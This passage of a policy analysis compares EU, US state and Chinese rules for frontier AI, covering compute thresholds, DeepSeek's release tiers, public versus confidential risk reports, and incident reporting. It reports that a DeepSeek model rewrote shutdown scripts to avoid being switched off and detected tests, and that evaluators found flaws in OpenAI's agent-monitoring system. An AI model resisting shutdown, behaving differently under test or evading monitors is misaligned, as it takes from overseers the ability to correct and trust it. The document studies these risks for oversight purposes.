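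The tests cover more than politics. They also look for racial and sexual discrimination, invasions of privacy and unreliable medical advice, which worry regulators everywhere. All of these tests concern content. They measure what a chatbot says in reply to a question, which is a poor way to find out what a model can do. A model could pass every test in the standard even if it could guide a novice through producing a pathogen, or break into a bank's computers when given the necessary tools. Under the 2024 text, companies are supposed to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of models to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. But the text sets no number of questions and no pass rate for these dangers.

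Defenders can answer that companies could reuse what they built to pass the content tests. A developer that has staff to write test questions, filters for dangerous requests and a model trained to refuse them could apply all three to requests about weapons. AI Safety in China makes a similar argument about TC260's guide to AI emergencies, which barely covers frontier risks but sets up procedures that could later be used for them. The argument is plausible for requests such as instructions for making a nerve agent. It is much less plausible for loss of control, because testers have to give an agent tools and hours of work to see whether it will escape from its environment, and they can learn little about that from a bank of 2,000 questions.

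### A review that outsiders cannot check

The public list shows which services have a filing but not how well they did in the security assessment. Researchers cannot tell whether a chatbot barely reached the 90% pass mark or gave almost no bad answers, or whether the CAC was more lenient with a well-connected company than with its competitors. A company whose application stalls has no published decisions to compare with its own case. Officials have wide discretion because the forbidden subjects include threats to the state, and outsiders cannot see how they use that discretion.

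The CAC has good reasons to keep some of the material secret. If it published its questions, for example, companies could train their models to pass those and neglect the rest. The EU's regulator also receives most of its safety documents in confidence. But neither point rules out publishing overall scores, or anonymous summaries of why the CAC returned applications.

Some Chinese experts want more openness, at least between companies and those who check them. The article in *Science* urged developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems. When TC260 released version 3.0, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which outside organisations verify a company's own assessment and regulators make spot checks (央广网, the website of China National Radio, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). This would make the results more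 reliable but would not necessarily make them public.

### Severe risks outside the filing

The most serious gap is that some models never go through filing. The rules cover only services for the public, so they do not apply to a model that a developer uses only for research. According to the *Science* article, they also exempt open-sourcing a model. A Chinese laboratory can therefore publish the weights of a powerful model without filing it. Filing is required only when someone offers the public in China a service based on the model, and by then people abroad may have downloaded it and removed its safeguards.

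Officials and their advisers have not always treated these risks as urgent. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That judgement is defensible for loss of control, but it doesn't extend to cyberattacks. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in hacking.

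Attitudes appear to have changed during 2026. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported on 10 September that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI, and version 3.0 followed four days later. Companies have also begun to act. In the autumn the newsletter covered a staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and Kimi's limits on help with cyberattacks. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

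These companies still act mostly by choice. The framework could become more than advice if TC260 turned the framework's sections on agents and loss of control into test standards and the CAC applied them to filings. The framework's guidance on labelling has already led to binding rules. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, has acknowledged that the present tests are incomplete. In the China National Radio report, he calls for regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. He does not mention testing whether models could help with weapons or escape human control.

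## Which risks count as systemic, and which models are covered

The EU's rules on severe risk cover large-scale manipulation of voters, unlike California's. China's binding rules depend instead on whether the public can use the service. These differences determine which models each set of rules covers, and therefore which developers have to test, document or report anything.

### What each law counts as a severe risk

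Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines systemic risk in two parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must be able to spread at scale through the products that firms build on the model.

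The first part of the definition excludes many ordinary harms. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice can hurt people, but weak models do that too, so the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. The Code of Practice makes it more concrete by naming four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

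California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly and precisely. It covers only single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. CSIS notes that earlier American bills required at least 100 deaths, and that New York and Illinois followed California in lowering the figure. The harm must also result from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or another serious crime with little human control, or escaping control altogether. The definition does not include large-scale manipulation or violations of fundamental rights.

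If fraudsters used a very persuasive model to take 1,000 euros from each of 100,000 pensioners, the 100 million euro loss would be far below California's threshold. The EU could still treat the risk as systemic if the fraud depended on the capabilities of an advanced model. A cyberattack on a power grid that killed 60 people could count under both laws.

Companies and courts can check a risk against a fixed number, but nobody can forecast very precisely how many deaths a model might cause. California's figure also applies to each incident separately, so a model that enabled 20 attacks with ten victims each would not meet it.

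China requires a filing for services with the power to shape public opinion or mobilise society. This test concerns a service's influence rather than a model's danger, so it involves no estimate of deaths or damage.

### Compute, revenue or the kind of service

In the EU, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. According to the European Commission, developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The threshold is only indicative, so a narrow model above it can fall outside the rules and a versatile model below it can be covered. Critics had attacked the AI Act's own definition as vague, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose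 AI models*, 2025).

The second threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above it has high-impact capabilities and therefore carries systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* page lists the criteria it must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the training compute. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when progress in algorithms or hardware makes this necessary.

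A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will, and can challenge the presumption in the notification by arguing that the model is well behind the frontier. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so a provider that postponed safety work while waiting for an answer would already be in breach.

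The three American state laws start at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. CSIS traces the figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order. The main duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford to comply, but not how dangerous its model is. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell could train the most capable model in the world and still be exempt from the main duties.

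According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 more above 10²⁵. By that count, the EU's threshold covered about six times as many models as the US states' threshold. But the compute figures are estimates, and the list omits models about which too little is public. Anthropic's Mythos, which alarmed the White House in April, is not among the three. It may have needed less compute, or Anthropic may not have released enough information for an estimate.

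China's filing rules set no threshold for compute or revenue, since they apply to services.

| | EU | California, New York, Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk | Influence on public opinion or social mobilisation |
| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No figure |
| Compute | 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, 10²⁵ for systemic risk | 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
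| Revenue | None | Over $500 million for the main duties | None |
| What the rules attach to | The model | The developer and its frontier models | The public service |

### Open-source and modified models

The AI Act gives open-source models an exemption, but many open-weight models do not qualify. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights, architecture and usage information. It may not charge for any of this. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a company loses the exemption if it charges commercial users while letting others use the model free. It also loses the exemption if it collects personal data in exchange for access, unless strictly for security.

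The exemption covers the two documentation duties and, for companies based outside the EU, the duty to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and training summary remain compulsory, which makes sense because people cannot tell from published weights which books or websites the developer used.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, so its developer has the same duties as one that keeps its weights secret.

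Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original. Its documentation then needs to cover only the changes and the new training data. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company that can't find out the original figure uses one-third of a legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP if the original carries systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP if it does not.

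### Three invented models

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a closed model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. A second company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights under a permissive licence. A software firm then fine-tunes a copy of this open-weight model on 20 billion tokens of legal documents. At six operations per parameter for each token, the totals are:

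- Closed model: 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- Open-weight model: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Fine-tuning the copy: 6 × 70 billion × 20 billion = 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

| | EU | American state laws | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | General-purpose and systemic-risk duties | Full duties for a large frontier developer | Filing if it powers a service for the Chinese public |
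| Open-weight model | Copyright policy and training summary only | None | None for publishing the weights; filing for a public service |
| Fine-tuned copy | No duties as a model provider | None | Filing or registration for a public service |

A small change near a threshold can alter which rules apply. If the second company had used 24 trillion tokens, its model would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP and lost the open-source exemption. If the American company earned only $300 million, it would still be a frontier developer but would not have to publish a safety framework.

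The software firm is far below the EU's threshold, which is one-third of the open-weight model's training compute. That is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about five trillion tokens of fine-tuning. If the original developer had kept its compute secret, the firm's threshold would be one-third of 10²³ FLOP, which is 63 times lower, and the firm would reach it at about 80 billion tokens.

The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms from unnecessary paperwork, but it is based on how much compute a firm uses to modify a model rather than on how the modification changes the model. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of its original training compute, so someone can make a much more dangerous copy without becoming its provider.

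### How well compute measures danger

The same objection applies to the main thresholds. Training compute was a reasonable guide to ability when developers improved their models mostly by making them larger and training them on more data. Developers now have at least three ways to make a model more capable without a matching rise in the compute counted toward the threshold.

When a developer distills a stronger model into a new one, the EU's compute count leaves out the stronger model's training. It also leaves out the compute a reasoning model uses to work through a problem before it answers. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they halved it every year, a developer could reproduce a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using only 10²⁵ FLOP a little over three years later.

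DeepSeek brought all three to lawmakers' attention in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged R1 to be roughly on par with a reasoning model OpenAI had released the previous September, and stressed how quickly and cheaply DeepSeek had built it, for a purported $6 million.

R1 is weaker evidence for cheap training than it first appeared. CSIS notes that the compute behind it, including hundreds of experiments, seems to have cost much more. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, warned against taking DeepSeek's claims at face value and said that the company might have distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation would be a problem for a compute threshold, because if a company can get much of a model's ability from a competitor's model, the compute it reports will understate what its own model can do.

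Some American legislators have tried to close the gap. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the final text does not mention distillation. CSIS doubts that the clause would have worked for long, since another technique could produce small, powerful models without distillation. A pending Michigan bill would instead cover a developer that had spent over $5 million on a model's compute and over $100 million on all its models in the past year, which would make it harder to hide the cost of failed experiments.

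Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, calls for an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with tests of capability. Compute suits this role because a company can estimate it before there is a model to test. It is also harder to manipulate than a test score, because a large training run leaves records of chip and electricity use. Developers can choose easy tests, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

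A compute threshold used as a first filter needs a second step to correct its mistakes, and only the EU has a strong one. The Commission can exempt a weak model from the extra duties and designate a dangerous one that was trained with little compute. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to report on dangerous smaller developers to the legislature, which could then have decided to cover them. The final law omits this step. Governor Newsom's objection when he vetoed SB 1047, that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones, therefore applies to SB 53 too.

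The EU's second step also has a weakness, because "high-impact capabilities" are relative to the best models of the day. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 will be no safer in 2028, but its provider could argue by then that it has fallen far behind the best models.

### DeepSeek's tiers for open weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that sorts models by capability, without using compute. The business daily 每日经济新闻 reports in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) that the policy is an internal framework, so no regulator enforces it. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

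DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that the company does this separately for each risk area. The separate comparisons matter because a model with an average overall score can still be better at hacking than any other model.

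| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, approval by the ethics committee |

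A model that DeepSeek has cleared for its website or API needs separate approval before the company can publish its weights. Downloaded weights come without the filters on DeepSeek's servers, so the company tests every candidate for open release without those filters, in all four areas. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that the policy distinguishes a model's ability to deceive from its tendency to do so, and treats risk as depending on both, and on the tools and setting a user gives the model.

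DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

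In future model cards, the descriptions that accompany a release, DeepSeek will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. But according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. Outsiders would therefore see the least evidence about L3 models, which are the most dangerous.

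The tiers also change as competitors release new models. There is a good argument for this, since publishing a model adds little danger if people can already download a stronger one. But DeepSeek's least cautious competitor then helps to set DeepSeek's standard. If another laboratory published a model that was excellent at hacking, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one as L1, without the committee's approval.

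A model in the lowest tier can still have some dangerous capabilities. In November, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but did not control, compared the company's current model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The dangerous capabilities of V4 Pro 0813 were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area, which would place it in L1, the lowest tier, under the new policy. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

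Without guardrails, the same model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant tests, compared with 12% with them. Deliberate attempts to get around its safeguards cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia AI urges caution about the shutdown result because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was in a test. Even so, the evaluation shows that a model behind the frontier can still behave badly when someone runs it without filters. DeepSeek's standard assessment for L1 models has to detect this behavior, because a model's tier does not reveal it.

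### Whether the likeness to the EU's list is convergence

DeepSeek's four risk areas nearly match those in the EU code but leave out radiological and nuclear threats. The policy also uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and the technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that it addresses risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities", a phrase close to the AI Act's own. Manipulation is an especially notable overlap with the EU code, because the American state laws leave it out.

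DeepSeek has a legal reason to follow the EU's list. It has not signed the code, so if it placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market, a policy that covers nearly the same risks in nearly the same terms would help it prove compliance. This motive is only an inference, since the company says it aims to manage risk while preserving the value of open source.

The ideas could also have reached DeepSeek through researchers in China. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red lines from a risk management framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The EU's AI Office selected Concordia AI and 19 other organisations for a workshop on outside evaluators in 2026. CSIS describes a similar exchange between Europe and the United States. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code, and the Stanford researcher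 Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and California's expert report. CSIS concludes that the rules evolved together and the EU did not simply export its own.

The convergence is real, but it is among developers and experts. Chinese law still applies to services offered to the public and exempts the publication of weights, which is the decision DeepSeek's policy governs. The two lists also lead to different oversight. The AI Office can question a provider's judgement and fine the provider, while DeepSeek's committee consists mainly of its own staff. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. A Chinese test standard that covered the four areas would be stronger evidence of convergence, as would a decision by DeepSeek to withhold the weights of a model that its competitors would have published.

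### What would settle the choice of trigger

Lawmakers could settle much of the dispute by collecting each major model's training compute, its developer's revenue, and its results on a common set of tests for severe risks. They could then count how many dangerous models each trigger missed and how many harmless ones it covered. If models below 10²⁵ FLOP regularly matched frontier models at cyberattacks or biology, compute would not work even as a first filter. If almost none came close, the objections about distillation and cheap training would matter much less in practice.

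A revenue threshold would track risk only if companies that earn little also rarely build dangerous models. There is no obvious reason to expect this, since investors can pay for a training run and a developer can give its model away. A better argument for the threshold is that it spares small laboratories the cost of compliance. Assessing that argument would require evidence of how much compliance costs them and whether it drives any out of the market.

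Capability is closest to what the laws are trying to control, but it would be a poor legal trigger if test results depended on who ran the test or if the model could recognise it. Concordia AI ran the same evaluations on several companies' models, with and without guardrails, which is the kind of comparison lawmakers need. It also found that models often recognised they were being tested on some benchmarks, which is the main reason not to rely on scores alone. A regulator would want different laboratories to repeat the tests, without filters and with enough time and tools to show a model's full ability.

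The AI Office is best placed to gather this evidence, because it can demand compute figures from providers and evaluate their models itself. For now, the EU's combination of compute and capability evidence is easier to defend than a fixed threshold or a test score alone. The regulator can use compute to identify early which models to examine, then use evidence of capability to cover a model below the threshold or exempt one above it.

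## Public disclosure or confidential reports: what each has revealed

Jurisdictions differ on who may read the results of a developer's model tests. California, New York and Illinois rely most on publication. In the EU, the fullest reports go to the AI Office, and the public may get only summaries. China's regulator publishes a register of the services it has accepted, but none of the evidence behind its decisions.

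The table shows who sees four kinds of information about the most capable models. The EU entries apply to developers that have signed the Code of Practice, and the US entries apply to those that count as large frontier developers.

| | European Union | American states | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | AI Office in full; public summary only where necessary | Public, with redactions | No duty to write one |
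| Test results | AI Office, in the model report; public summary only where necessary | Public summary for each new frontier model | CAC only |
| Training data | Public summary; more detail for the AI Office on request | Public summary in California, under AB 2013 | CAC receives the results of the company's own checks |
| Internal use of models | AI Office, if the model counts as on the market | Public plan in the framework; confidential risk summaries for a state agency | Nobody, since internal research needs no filing |

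When one jurisdiction makes a document public, officials elsewhere can read it too, as those in Brussels and Beijing can with the framework that OpenAI publishes for California. The disagreement over disclosure therefore matters most for information that no regime makes public, especially full test results and how laboratories use unreleased models internally.

### The case for publication

A published document reaches many more people than a regulator employs, including some who know the subject better than the regulator's staff. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI relied entirely on published documents. Publication also lets people cite a company's past promises. Because earlier versions were public, the Future of Life Institute could show that four developers had weakened their pledges to pause.

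Outsiders can also see when a public document is missing. Many of the training summaries that companies must publish in the EU are sketchy or missing. That is a poor result, but it gave journalists and the AI Office something to act on. If a company had sent the AI Office an equally sketchy confidential report, the public would not have known.

China's register shows what the public loses when reports are confidential. Readers learned far more about DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 from the evaluation the company commissioned than they could from any register entry. But that evaluation was voluntary, and a company that expected worse results could choose not to commission one.

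### The case for confidentiality

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

The first reason is easy to accept when a company redacts how a filter works or where a monitoring system fails. The commercial reason is harder to judge because a secret about AI research can also affect safety. If a laboratory has found a way to make its research much faster, publishing the method could help every competitor build dangerous models sooner. But the company would want to hide the method even if it cared only about profit, so an outsider can't tell from a redaction which motive led to it.

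Confidentiality may also make reports more candid. A company that expects competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers to read its report may choose the safest wording, or avoid a test whose result it would have to publish. It has less reason to do this when only a few experts will read the report, although it may still be guarded with a regulator that can fine it.

Organisations that hold confidential reports become targets for theft. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole one of its keys for accessing public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

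### One risk report in two versions

METR has also produced the best evidence on how public and confidential reports differ, because it has read both versions of the same document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the dangers of the company's own models. It covers the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend (misalignment) and the risks of AI that speeds up or automates AI research. It also includes a review by Anthropic's model, Claude, of the misalignment assessment.

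*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that in the public version of its report the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. As a result, it raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. No outsider could have found that gap by comparing published documents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, another commentary, Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing much that it did not have to, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

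METR could partly check that assumption. In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

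The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but someone who read only that sentence would have thought Anthropic further from doubling its speed than its staff believed. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

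This is some evidence that companies are more candid in private. It is also an argument for publication, because the public learned of the private wording only after an outsider had read both versions and had permission to describe the difference.

### What METR found inside Anthropic, and what it could not publish

On the same day as that review, 5 November, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much faster the company is improving its models and how much of the increase is due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff analysed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, and held about fifteen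 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

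That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

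Readers cannot check much of this themselves. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. It said the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could show other laboratories how to go faster.

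Even so, the study made public some facts that ordinary disclosure would have missed. METR plotted models that Anthropic was using internally but had not released, dating each from the day when most employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these points change the picture. With released models alone, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the internal models are included. (RSI in the title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

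This is a serious problem for rules that start at release, because someone who read every transparency report under SB 53 could still miss the change that METR detected. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full study and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. If Congress could keep the study secret, elected officials would have the evidence and competitors would not.

Anthropic's redactions appear to have been heaviest where the information was most valuable to competitors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any of it, but removed nothing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study whether AI agents inside their companies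 might escape control. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text.

Companies therefore seem able to publish a good deal about misalignment without much harm to their business. The comparison is rough, because the review by Jurkovic and colleagues was light and relied only on the company's internal report, so it contained fewer secrets to remove. A disclosure rule could still make publication the default for evidence about a model's behaviour and confidential reports the default for evidence about how a laboratory speeds up research.

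### Access on the company's terms

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results, though Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It links the arrangement to the promise of outside auditing it made in the White House Accord.

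OpenAI let an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July, and METR published the results in October. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. A METR employee had found similar weaknesses at Anthropic in March.

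Exercises like these can reveal what a document review can't, because a company can honestly report that it monitors its agents without knowing that the monitoring has gaps. The timing also suggests a compromise between security and public disclosure, since a company can fix a flaw before the evaluators describe it publicly.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

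The November study supports part of this criticism. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without a conflict of interest review that person's work. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

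But METR has not seemed afraid to offend. Besides criticising the wording in August, it published a harsh review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. The weakness lies more in the arrangement than in the people, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Unlike METR, the AI Office can demand documents and fine a company that refuses. But it may still need experienced staff who can spend weeks at a time on site, as METR's have.

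### How far to trust a company's own report

The review of the February report is the clearest warning about reports that companies write themselves. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic's argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

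A careful outsider might catch some of these errors of reasoning in a public text, but checking the underlying facts would be harder. METR noted that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the survey itself, which Anthropic only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

METR agreed with Anthropic's low rating in August, and Anthropic had itself disclosed the gap in its classifiers. The faults METR found were in the strength of the company's argument and in how close the company said it was to its own threshold. A legislator could reasonably trust such a report to cover the right subjects, but not trust its conclusion on a close call. Close calls are usually where a company's rules apply, and a small change in an estimate can decide whether it needs stronger safeguards.

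All of this evidence comes from companies that voluntarily gave outsiders access, and most of it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic may be more open than its competitors, in which case the differences between public and private reports could be larger at other companies. It may also have been easier to criticise because it wrote more. Starting in 2028, audits under Illinois's SB 315 will also cover unwilling companies.

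### Comparing both reports on the same model

The most useful comparison would be between the confidential model report and the public summary in California for a model covered by both the EU code and SB 53. The AI Office could do this, since it already has a right to see both documents. Experts bound to secrecy could mark each statement about risk in the confidential report as the same in the public summary, softer there, or missing.

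They would then have to ask why each item was left out. Publishing it might help an attacker, help a competitor, or only embarrass the company. The EU's preference for confidential reports would look well founded if almost everything fell into the first two groups, but if much of it was merely embarrassing, the case for publishing more would be strong. The Office could publish the number of items in each group for each company without revealing the items themselves.

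An experiment could measure how redactions affect readers' estimates of risk. One group of specialists would estimate a model's risk from the public report and another from the full one. If their estimates were similar, the redactions would matter little. Anthropic has already given METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of one report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

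Delayed disclosure could settle some of the argument about trade secrets, because a method for speeding up research loses commercial value as competitors discover it or something better. If Anthropic released the evidence behind the November study after a year or two, other researchers could check whether METR had judged it correctly and whether the redactions had protected anything valuable.

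## Reporting a serious incident: one case under each regime

Officials can use incident reports, which describe what has already gone wrong, to check the expectations that developers set out in their model reports. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California began requiring them in January 2026. The first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

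### What counts, and how fast a developer must report it

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Article 55 sets no reporting deadline beyond "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, which run from when a developer learns that its model was involved. It also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

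California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

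New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach closely. Neither was in force in July 2026.

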